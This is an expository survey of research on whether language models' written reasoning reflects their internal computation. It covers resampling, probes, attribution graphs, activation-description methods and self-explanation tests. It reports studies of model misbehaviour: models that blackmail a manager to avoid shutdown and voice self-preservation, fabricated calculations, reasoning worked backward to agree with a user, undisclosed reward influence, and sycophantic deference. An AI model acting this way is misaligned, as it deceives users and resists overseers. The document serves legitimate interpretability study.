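Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, had used a similar method on single sentences. For each sentence, they ran 100 continuations from just before it and 100 from just after it. Of those from before, they kept only the ones in which the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place. They measured how much the whole distribution of final answers differed between the two sets.

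One problem in the study asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model at first reasoned towards 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. In sentence 13 of its reasoning, the model decided to convert the number to decimal. It got 419,430, worked out that this needs 19 binary digits, noticed the conflict with its earlier answer, and eventually found the reason.

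Resampling identified sentence 13 as the turning point. Early answering missed it because the model had decided to do the conversion but hadn't yet carried it out. More generally, sentences that perform calculations ranked highest under early answering, while those that make a plan or go back on an earlier step ranked highest under resampling. A plan can make the calculations after it almost inevitable, so the answer changes visibly during the calculation even though the plan determined it. Bogdan and colleagues tested this on only ten problems, mainly with one model of 14 billion weights.

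Du and colleagues raise two objections to this measure of importance. It records how much the answers shifted but not whether they moved towards the final answer, so a step that only reshuffles the wrong answers can look important. It also becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same sentence at a given point, because hardly any alternatives remain to compare. Their own measure avoids both problems, but it gives almost no advantage to such a predictable sentence, even if that step is essential.

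Both methods use only text that the model wrote itself, which matters because models often treat outside edits differently. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that a manager plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing the manager. The researchers inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in another context had little effect on the rate of blackmail. The effects were much larger when the researchers instead sampled the model at the point of insertion until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning, and in some cases the blackmail stopped completely.

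This weakens one conclusion people draw from the mistake test, that a model ignored its reasoning if it kept its answer after someone inserted an error. The model may instead have detected and corrected the error, which requires using the reasoning.

Deleting a step has a similar problem, since the model may write it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until an idea stayed out of the reasoning altogether. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The experiment found no evidence that the models acted to save themselves, although a reader would naturally conclude this from their chains of thought. As the researchers say, the experiment doesn't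 rule out an influence that the model never writes down.

They also used resampling to trace how an unmentioned hint affects an answer. They took 40 chains of thought that had followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it, and pasted longer and longer opening portions into a prompt that didn't contain the hint. The chance of the wrong answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Some rise was inevitable, because each of these chains ended at that answer, but a gradual rise suggests that the hint had biased many small choices. The models also wrote "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, 30% less when the hint was present.

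Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. It fits Zaman and Srivastava's finding that part of a hint's effect passes through reasoning that doesn't mention the hint. It also shows why the conditions proposed by Jia and colleagues aren't enough. The model does reason its way to the professor's answer, but a reader can't find any single false statement that reveals the influence.

The same thing can happen without a planted hint. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical apart from names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. Models almost never mention such factors in their reasoning, but the names changed which considerations Qwen3-8B raised, such as whether a previous job had been too senior. On average, these differences in reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect on its decisions.

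### Redundant steps and private meanings

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) also found that only a small share of steps affect the answer, mixed among many "decorative" ones that merely look like reasoning. The paper describes its method as approximate, and "decorative" is a loaded word for what it measures. A step that has no effect on the answer may be empty, but it may also be a true report of something the model did but didn't strictly need. Someone who adds up a bill, gets £84 and adds it up again to be sure will usually get £84 again. The second sum doesn't change the answer, but a record of it is still accurate. Similarly, a model may reach an answer by two routes and write down both. Deleting either one would then have no effect, although both contributed.

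The opposite mistake is to assume that a step means what it appears to mean because the answer depends on it. *State over Tokens (2025)* goes further than METR's comparison with a scratchpad, arguing that what a person reads in the written steps may have little to do with how the model uses them. A person might similarly write "milk" on a list as a reminder to phone a friend who runs a dairy. If someone else crossed it out, the friend wouldn't get a call, but anyone reading the list would think it was about shopping.

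The paraphrase test provides some evidence against private meanings, because a code hidden in the exact wording shouldn't survive rewording. But a paraphrase usually keeps the same numbers and facts in the same order, and a model could store information in any of those.

How the answer changes is better evidence than whether it changes. When Lanham and colleagues' model was given 20% in place of 24%, it calculated 20% of 30% and got 6%, as a person following the sentence would. If edits to many different steps change a model's later working in the way their ordinary meaning predicts, it becomes hard to believe that the steps are written in a private code. A test that records only whether the answer changed can't provide this evidence, since crossing out "milk" would also have changed something.

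## Comparing the written reasoning with the model's internal activity

Editing a chain of thought can show that an answer depends on a written step, but not what the network was computing as it wrote that step. To find that out, researchers have to examine the network's activations, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers.

### What a probe can show

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's answer to a multiple-choice question is already in its activations halfway through its reasoning. They can train a probe to look for it:

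1. They have the model answer thousands of four-option questions, save its activations and note which option it chose each time.
2. They take the activation vector $h$ from one layer and one token. The probe turns it into four scores, $Wh + b$, and then into probabilities for A, B, C and D.
3. They adjust the numbers in $W$ and $b$ until the probe gives a high probability to the option the model went on to choose.
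4. They test the probe on new questions.

The probe learns to predict the model's own answer, right or wrong, because the aim is to study the model rather than solve the questions. If the probe does much better than the 25% expected from guessing, the activations contain information about the model's answer.

Even if a probe can read information accurately from a model's activations, that doesn't show that the model uses it. In the drug example, the model processes the trial figures and may also represent drug A's good reputation. A probe could read that reputation accurately even if only the figures affected the answer. To show that the model uses the information, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change that part of the activations and see whether the answer changes.

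A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the information may be there in a form or place that the probe can't read.

### How early the answer appears

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to compare what a model's activations contain with what its chain of thought has revealed so far. They tested two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and GPT-OSS-120B, on two sets of questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU with 5,280 usable questions, most of which test recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 of the harder GPQA questions, which usually take several steps to answer.

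Ordinary linear probes, like the one described above, performed poorly. On MMLU-Redux, the best one for R1 was right only 31.85% of the time, averaged over all points in the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues think this is because the network stores its current answer only at particular tokens, so a probe that reads a single token usually misses it.

They therefore used attention probes, which can draw on every token up to the current point. In simplified form, the probe gives each token $t$ a weight $\alpha_t$, averages the activations using those weights, and classifies the result:

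$$\bar h = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(W\bar h + b).$$

The softmax function converts scores into probabilities. The probe learns which tokens to weight heavily, and its accuracy on the same test was 87.98%.

A more powerful probe could compute the answer itself from information about the question. To rule this out, the researchers trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. This is a weak control, because random labels contain no pattern that any probe could carry over to new questions. The probe's simple design is better evidence that it was mostly reading information already present in the model's internal activity.

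The researchers compared the probes with two other ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished response. The first was forced early answering, which cuts off the reasoning and makes the model choose an option. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and either predicted the model's final choice or indicated that the answer was unclear.

On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers were often right from the start, while the reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. To summarise the difference, the researchers measured how quickly each method's accuracy rose over a response and subtracted one slope from the other:

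| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These figures compare how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose, not how accurate each was. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 70% to 90% over a response and the reader's rises from 20% to 80%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.6, so the difference is 0.4. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead throughout, the difference would be zero. R1's 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond therefore means that the two improved at nearly the same rate. The reader may still have predicted the answer less accurately than the probe.

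Part of the early gap also comes from the reader's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question, not to treat discussion of an option as support for it, and to decline when in doubt, while the probe always gave a best guess. These rules don't explain the whole gap, because when the model was forced to answer early, it could often give its final answer before writing the reasoning. Du and colleagues lacked this evidence when they found that many answers were predictable from the first step.

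One question asked what "New World Order" meant. Before the reasoning began, a probe of R1's internal activity gave over 90% probability to option B. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first predicted the answer that fits Python 2. At step 38, R1 noted a difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

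Boppana and colleagues call reasoning like the first example "performative". The word suggests pretence, which the experiment can't show. A person who recognises the answer to a quiz question may still go through the other options to be safe, and a model's later text could also serve as a check, even if it rarely changes the answer. The results of stopping R1's reasoning early fit this explanation. When the researchers cut it off once the probe was 95% confident, R1 used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of its accuracy. The omitted text usually made no difference to whether the answer was right, but sometimes it did.

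The gap was smaller in small models, which had to write more of their reasoning before the answer became readable. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that a larger model changed its answer less often after reasoning.

### Whether changes of mind are real

If a model wrote "Wait, let me reconsider" equally often whether or not its activations showed a settled answer, readers couldn't use such remarks to judge whether it was still undecided. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They then separated out the responses in which the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

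On MMLU-Redux, changes of mind made up 2.0% of the steps in R1's confident responses and 4.5% in its less confident ones. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. Together with the paper's overall rates, these figures imply that roughly 85% of R1's changes of mind, and about 90% of GPT-OSS's, occurred in the less confident responses. Those responses also contained most of the steps, so the twofold difference in rates is a better measure of the effect than these shares.

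The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that changes of mind appear almost exclusively where the probes show large shifts in belief. But a response would count as less confident if the probe stayed at 70% throughout, without any shift. The results on timing were mixed. On MMLU-Redux, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as at other times, but there was no such pattern on GPQA-Diamond. The results also changed substantially with the size of the window. So a remark about reconsidering is some evidence that the model's answer was unsettled, but it doesn't reliably mark when the answer changed.

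### Tracing a computation through the network

Probes can show when an answer becomes readable, but not how the network reached it. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed a method for following the intermediate steps. They and others at Anthropic then applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A single unit in a network usually responds to many unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, made of units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. For Haiku, the substitute had 30 million. To trace one prompt, the researchers:

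1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. They keep these patterns fixed.
2. Run the substitute, adding a correction wherever its result differs from the original's, so that the final output matches exactly.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has strength $w_{s \to t}$, the contribution is $a_s w_{s \to t}$.
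4. Remove the minor contributions and group features with related meanings. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
5. Suppress or strengthen features in the original model, and check that its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential, because the graph describes the substitute and the original may work differently.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that change, although the graph also showed such a link operating alongside the two-step path.

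### How the model added 36 and 59

The addition example mentioned earlier shows the same method applied to a calculation that the model then tried to explain. For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths running in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other worked out the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

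The network combined the two. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

Haiku's explanation, the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, is partly right, since the network did combine the 6 and the 9. But the explanation also described carrying and adding the tens, while the graph showed a rough estimate of the whole sum. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations.

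The model had memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but it used that fact as part of a general method rather than just reciting it. The "6 + 9" feature was also active in many texts that contain no sum. In one, a citation to volume 36 of a journal, the model had to predict the year of publication. If the journal's numbering implies a starting point of 1959, the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

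### A real calculation, an invented one and one worked backwards

Lindsey and colleagues next compared three chains of thought that look similar on the page. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its written steps implied.

In another case, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one, and gave a number. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so the number was probably a guess. The researchers call this "bullshitting" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true. They acknowledge that their method may have missed a calculation.

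The remaining prompt used the same cosine but added that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model still had to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph showed it working backward from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then wrote down as the cosine. A reader would see an ordinary calculation that happened to confirm the user's answer.

To test this account, the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5, and the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the chain of thought for the cosine problem consistently ended at the new suggestion, but the model always got 8 as the square root of 64.

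Tracing the model's internal activity goes further than an ordinary hint test, which can show that a hint changed the answer but not how. In this case, the hint led the model to produce a false intermediate step, and the researchers could follow the arithmetic behind it. But they already had a good idea of what to look for, and someone auditing an unfamiliar response wouldn't.

### What the tracing method misses

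Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in these the graphs capture only a small part of what the network did. These examples can show that a model sometimes misdescribes its reasoning, but not how often.

The method's biggest omission is attention. It keeps the attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered B because of a feature active on the token after "(B)", but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. This limitation is serious here because most hint tests use multiple-choice questions. In the cosine example, too, the graph couldn't show why the model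 drew on the user's answer.

The method also leaves out:

- **What the substitute fails to reproduce.** The corrections have no interpretation, and in a garbled request for malicious code they accounted for almost everything on the garbled words.
- **Features that something has switched off.** Haiku tends to decline questions by default, and recognising a famous name suppresses that tendency. A graph of active features doesn't show a refusal that the network has suppressed.
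- **Any guarantee of the same mechanism.** With the corrections, the substitute always gives the right output, but it could do so by a different route.

Without the corrections, the substitute matches the original model much less closely. The largest substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases, which excluded tokens the original had found easy to predict.

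Later work may fill the gap around attention. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a method for identifying the signals that cause one token to attend to another. The method works on the original model rather than a substitute.

### Swapping features between two runs

Another kind of causal intervention copies features from a run where a model reasons step by step into one where it doesn't. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, tried this on two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion weights. They gave each model school mathematics problems, either alone or after three examples with step-by-step solutions.

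They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a short list of active features. For a chosen set of features $S$, they replaced the values from the plain run with those from the step-by-step run, left the rest alone, and measured

$$\Delta \log P = \log P_{\text{patched}}(\text{answer}) - \log P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{answer}).$$

Swapping 20 features usually made the correct answer more likely in the larger model, but did not reliably help in the smaller one. Chen and colleagues conclude that prompting for a chain of thought makes a model's reasoning more faithful if the model is large enough.

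The experiment doesn't support that conclusion well. The researchers took activations from layer 2 at the end of the prompt, so the features came from reading worked examples, not from reasoning the model had written about the problem. Even a clean result would show only that the examples changed the computation, not whether the model's own written steps reported that computation.

In the larger model, randomly chosen features often worked better than the ones that differed most between the two runs, scoring 4.3 against 1.2 in one comparison. Chen and colleagues infer that the useful information is spread over many features, which is possible. The result also makes it harder to say that any particular feature carries the reasoning.

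### Training a model to describe activations

Someone still has to work out what features mean. Some recent methods instead produce a description in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, which it received as part of its prompt. The training tasks had known answers, such as which words came before or after the token that supplied the activations, or what hidden instructions the other model had received. They hope the trained model will also answer correctly when nobody knows the answer.

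Later work found problems with both what oracles leave out and what they assert. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether the oracle can put it into words, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that the hint had no effect. Users also can't rely on how sure the oracle sounds. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that signs of uncertainty in a model's activations don't show up in the confidence it writes. The paper describes asking several times and keeping only answers that mostly agree as one remedy, but an oracle can make the same mistake every time.

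Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without known answers. One model turns an activation vector $h$ into a written description. A second model sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector, giving $\hat h$. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The researchers measure success as

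$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation vector. The score is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if it is perfect. Their final systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Checking the descriptions

A description can score well without being true, or even readable. Before the main training, the researchers taught both models on summaries that Claude had written of the text leading up to each activation. A penalty also kept the describing model close to this style. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that this penalty trades reconstruction accuracy for closeness to the original writing. So the fluent, explanatory tone comes partly from Claude's summaries and isn't evidence that the description is right.

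Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions by rewording them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that the descriptions don't rely on a hidden code. They also edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at that point mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The intervention worked only about half the time.

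That edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the instructions contained code that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and altered the activations accordingly, Opus gave odd numbers much more often. The edit contained no numbers for the model to copy, so this is good evidence that the descriptions had captured an influence that the reply didn't mention.

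In another case, a user asked Opus to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. The user would naturally think the answer came from the tool, much as someone might think a model had used the trial table when it had only repeated a drug's reputation.

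The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. That is a reasonable reading, but the descriptions could also be wrong about deception.

The descriptions contain many false statements, including made-up quotations and names of people who don't appear in the text. Further training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. General themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

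The researchers could measure these errors because they had the text the model was reading. There is no such record to check claims about what the model believed or intended, so an error rate measured on statements such as "the passage concerns Korean history" may not apply to statements such as "the model suspects a test".

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) identifies a related weakness in the training, which compares each reconstruction with one target vector and does not require the description to rule out other accounts. Suppose a model has read a table of trial results favouring drug A and a remark that the user prefers A. A description that mentions both could reconstruct the activations well without showing which one determined the answer. The reconstructing model is also built from the early layers of the original, so a description that restates the prompt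 may reproduce much of the activation because those layers process similar text again.

A better reconstruction score doesn't necessarily mean more useful descriptions either. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) counts the score's use in comparing models as an advantage, but the system for Opus 4.6 scored lower than those for two smaller Claude models and still did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained information the researchers expected to find. Editing a description and predicting the effect is a stronger check, because a wrong account of the cause should usually predict the wrong change.

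### The claim that reasoning is mainly internal

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should treat a model's changing activations, rather than its written text, as the main place where it reasons. Wang compares this with the rival views that models reason mainly through the written steps, or that any extra computation would help about as much, whatever form it took.

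Each view has some evidence. Activations can contain an answer before it appears in the text, and other researchers have improved models' reasoning by changing a few internal features without prompting for a chain of thought. Written steps matter most when a system forces the answer to depend on them, such as by passing them to a program that solves the problem. The results with meaningless filler tokens support the view that computation itself is what helps. Wang gives little weight to probe results alone, for the reason given above, and more to experiments that change something while holding the amount of computation fixed.

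Wang also ran such comparisons on three models. For each set of questions, the table shows which kind of intervention gave the best accuracy at the same computing cost:

| Questions | Best intervention | Lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K-Platinum) | Changing activations | 1.9 points |
| Questions that required a written search plan (HotpotQA) | Changing written steps | 2.3 points |
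| Harder mathematics (MATH) | Adding computation | 3.4 points |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | No consistent winner | 0.6 points |

On school mathematics, corrupting the written steps while preserving the important activations did 4.9 points less damage than corrupting those activations while preserving the steps. On HotpotQA, corrupting the written steps did 1.9 points more damage.

These results fit the paper's title poorly. Changing activations worked best on only one of the four sets, the one with the easiest mathematics, where a large model often needs little written working. Wang calls such questions the ordinary case and the others exceptions, and presents the claim as a default assumption rather than a universal rule. But people use reasoning models largely for difficult problems, so the school problems may not be the ordinary case. The differences are also small. Wang accepts that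 it would count against the claim if fair comparisons repeatedly showed that changing the text had more effect than changing activations, or that extra computation alone brought the same gains.

Other evidence counts against a general version of the claim. On GPQA-Diamond, R1's answer became readable in its activations at about the same rate as it became clear in the text, as one would expect if the written steps were helping to produce it. In Lanham and colleagues' test, the model did the multiplication internally but used the altered percentage from the written reasoning.

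## Whether a model's account of itself predicts its behaviour

Most people who use a model can't examine its activations. They can only read its explanations, often to work out what it will do in other cases. An observer can test an explanation by using it to predict the model's answer to a changed question. Researchers call an explanation's usefulness for such predictions counterfactual simulatability.

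### A stated rule and two altered cases

In the drug example, suppose the model recommends A. It explains that it chose the drug with fewer serious side effects in the trial and gave no weight to reputation. An observer can apply this rule to two altered prompts:

- The trial figures change places, so that they favour B. The rule predicts B.
- The figures stay the same, but the prompt adds that most doctors consider B safer. The rule predicts A.

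If the model answers B both times, its explanation was right about the figures but wrong about reputation.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) defines the test formally. The observer reads an input $x$, the model's answer and its explanation $e_x$, and forms an expectation $h_{e_x}(x')$ about the answer to a new input $x'$. The observer may also decide that the explanation doesn't settle the new case. To do well on the test, an explanation must therefore apply to inputs beyond the original, and the resulting predictions must be right. An explanation like "I weighed all the evidence" supports so few predictions that it can hardly lead to a wrong one.

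An observer can predict a model's answer correctly without help from its explanation. Most people would guess, without reading an explanation, that swapping the figures changes the answer. If a model recommended A whatever the prompt contained, an observer who always expected A would get a perfect score even if the explanation was useless. Researchers therefore have to measure the observer's score without the explanation and subtract it from the score with the explanation.

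Suppose an observer predicts 70 of 100 altered cases correctly without the explanations and 79 with them. The gain is 9 percentage points. Only 30 errors were available to correct, so the explanations achieved 30% of the possible improvement:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}} = \frac{0.79 - 0.70}{1 - 0.70} = 0.30.$$

### How much the explanations help

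*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In six of the seven datasets, each question gave a short profile and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. The seventh contained dilemmas about whom a car should hit.

For most of the datasets, the altered cases were other real records that differed from the original in at most two details. This avoided medically impossible patients and kept the new case close enough for the explanation to apply. With a less similar case, the explanation may not help predict the answer. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, but that doesn't show how it would answer if asked whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill.

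Five observer models, including some of the 18, predicted the models' behaviour in 7,000 altered cases with and without the explanations. The explanations raised the observers' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar comparison with both human users and model judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

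The benefit varied widely by subject, averaging 42.8% of the possible improvement for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, four men would die if the car continued and four women would die if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone relying on its explanation would have predicted that it would continue.

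For the ten models the paper tabulates, all five observers made the wrong prediction after seeing between about 6% and 15% of explanations. Some errors were unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different attempts, but this explains only part of the shortfall. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have achieved 77.8% of the possible improvement, while observers who saw its explanations achieved 35.6%.

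To test whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour simply because they contain sensible reasoning about the question, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on the normalised scale. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

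However, the substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of it came from content that another model would also write to justify the same answer. The remaining advantage could arise without a model inspecting how it reached that answer. A model that generally gives great weight to cholesterol will tend to cite it and rely on it in similar cases, even if cholesterol didn't affect its answer about the patient in question.

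### Training models on the test

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that passes this kind of test. One version of the training used hints, such as the user's opinion about the answer:

1. The model answers a question with a hint in the prompt, then answers it again without the hint.
2. A second model reads the first response, including the reasoning, and predicts the answer without the hint.
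3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its own reasoning to describe the hint's influence correctly. It gets up to ten attempts.
4. Training makes the successful version more likely and the original less likely.

The training rewards the model for admitting when a hint changed its answer and for not attributing its answer to a hint that made no difference. It doesn't discourage the model from following hints.

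Training GPT-OSS-120B this way raised the share of hint-driven answers that the second model caught from 12% to 87% on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with false alarms below 3%. The low false-alarm rate suggests that GPT-OSS hadn't simply learned to say it had used a hint whenever it saw one. Results also improved on types of hint not used in training. In a separate comparison with Qwen3-235B, training beat the best written instructions by 25 points on a score that combines missed hints and false alarms.

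One question was whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut, which he had been saving for the morning. The user thought it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS noted the user's opinion, then argued that the matter was minor and answered no. After training, it wrote that it would have answered yes, but "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". It still gave the answer the user wanted, but a reader could now tell that it was deferring to the user's opinion.

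The gains were much smaller without planted hints. A separate version of the training altered questions by changing their subject or reversing what they asked, and accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Learning to disclose hints didn't help with these questions. The method also did little for hints against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. On the combined score, Qwen3-235B improved from 53% to 57% for such hints, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. Training can therefore teach a model to disclose a particular kind of influence, but there is little evidence yet that it produces a general ability to explain itself.

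### Changing the report or changing the behaviour

Training can make a model's explanations match its behaviour by changing either one. To tell which had changed, Hase and Potts also had an observer predict the model's behaviour from its answers alone. In the tests with hints, this observer did about as well after training as before, so the improvement came from the reasoning. On two of the four sets of ordinary altered questions, this observer improved too, because the models' answers had become easier to predict. The explanations contributed little to the improvement on those two sets.

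Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose training models on both kinds of change. Ordinary training scores each response separately, so it can't detect a contradiction between two of them. They would add a function $\phi$ that scores related responses together, for instance giving 0 if two responses are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Training would then try to raise

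$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\right],$$

the average score over pairs of inputs $x$ and responses $y$. One of the responses can be the model's description of its own behaviour. The researchers call it self-description when training changes the description to fit the behaviour, and self-alignment when it changes the behaviour to fit the description.

Suppose a model describes itself as basing its answers on trial figures, but its answers actually repeat a drug's reputation. Training in self-description would teach it to report that it relies on reputation, while training in self-alignment would teach it to follow the figures. If the only goal is to predict the trained model's answers, either method works equally well.

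The difference matters to someone investigating the model's past advice. After self-alignment, the model would give the same explanation as before, but the explanation would now be true. The investigator could not tell from its wording that last month's recommendations were based on reputation. Self-alignment also makes sense only if the stated rule is good.

A model can also be consistent without being useful. One that always recommends A, and says that it does, describes itself accurately. Pres and colleagues recognise that a model can avoid contradictions by becoming overly cautious, so they recommend continuing to reward helpful answers. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

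### Planting a thought and asking about it

The claim that models repeat what people say is most plausible when a model describes its own inner life. Its training text is full of people saying what they were thinking, so it could write "I was thinking about bread" whatever its activations contained. Such a statement is also hard to check, because nobody normally knows what the model should have reported.

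Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by planting the state himself:

1. He recorded a model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. This gave a vector $v$ that represents bread.
2. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network and asked whether it detected one.
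3. On some trials, he added the vector to the activations $h$ in one layer, giving $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. On others, he changed nothing.
4. He counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought and named the right concept, and did so before otherwise mentioning the word.

The last condition matters because a model that has already started writing about bread could infer what had happened from its own text.

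Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, although the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Injecting the same vectors didn't make Opus answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

Most trials still failed. After an injection of "ocean", Opus replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections could take over its answer entirely. Detection also depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the injection. Even successful reports contained details he couldn't check, such as a thought feeling "overly intense".

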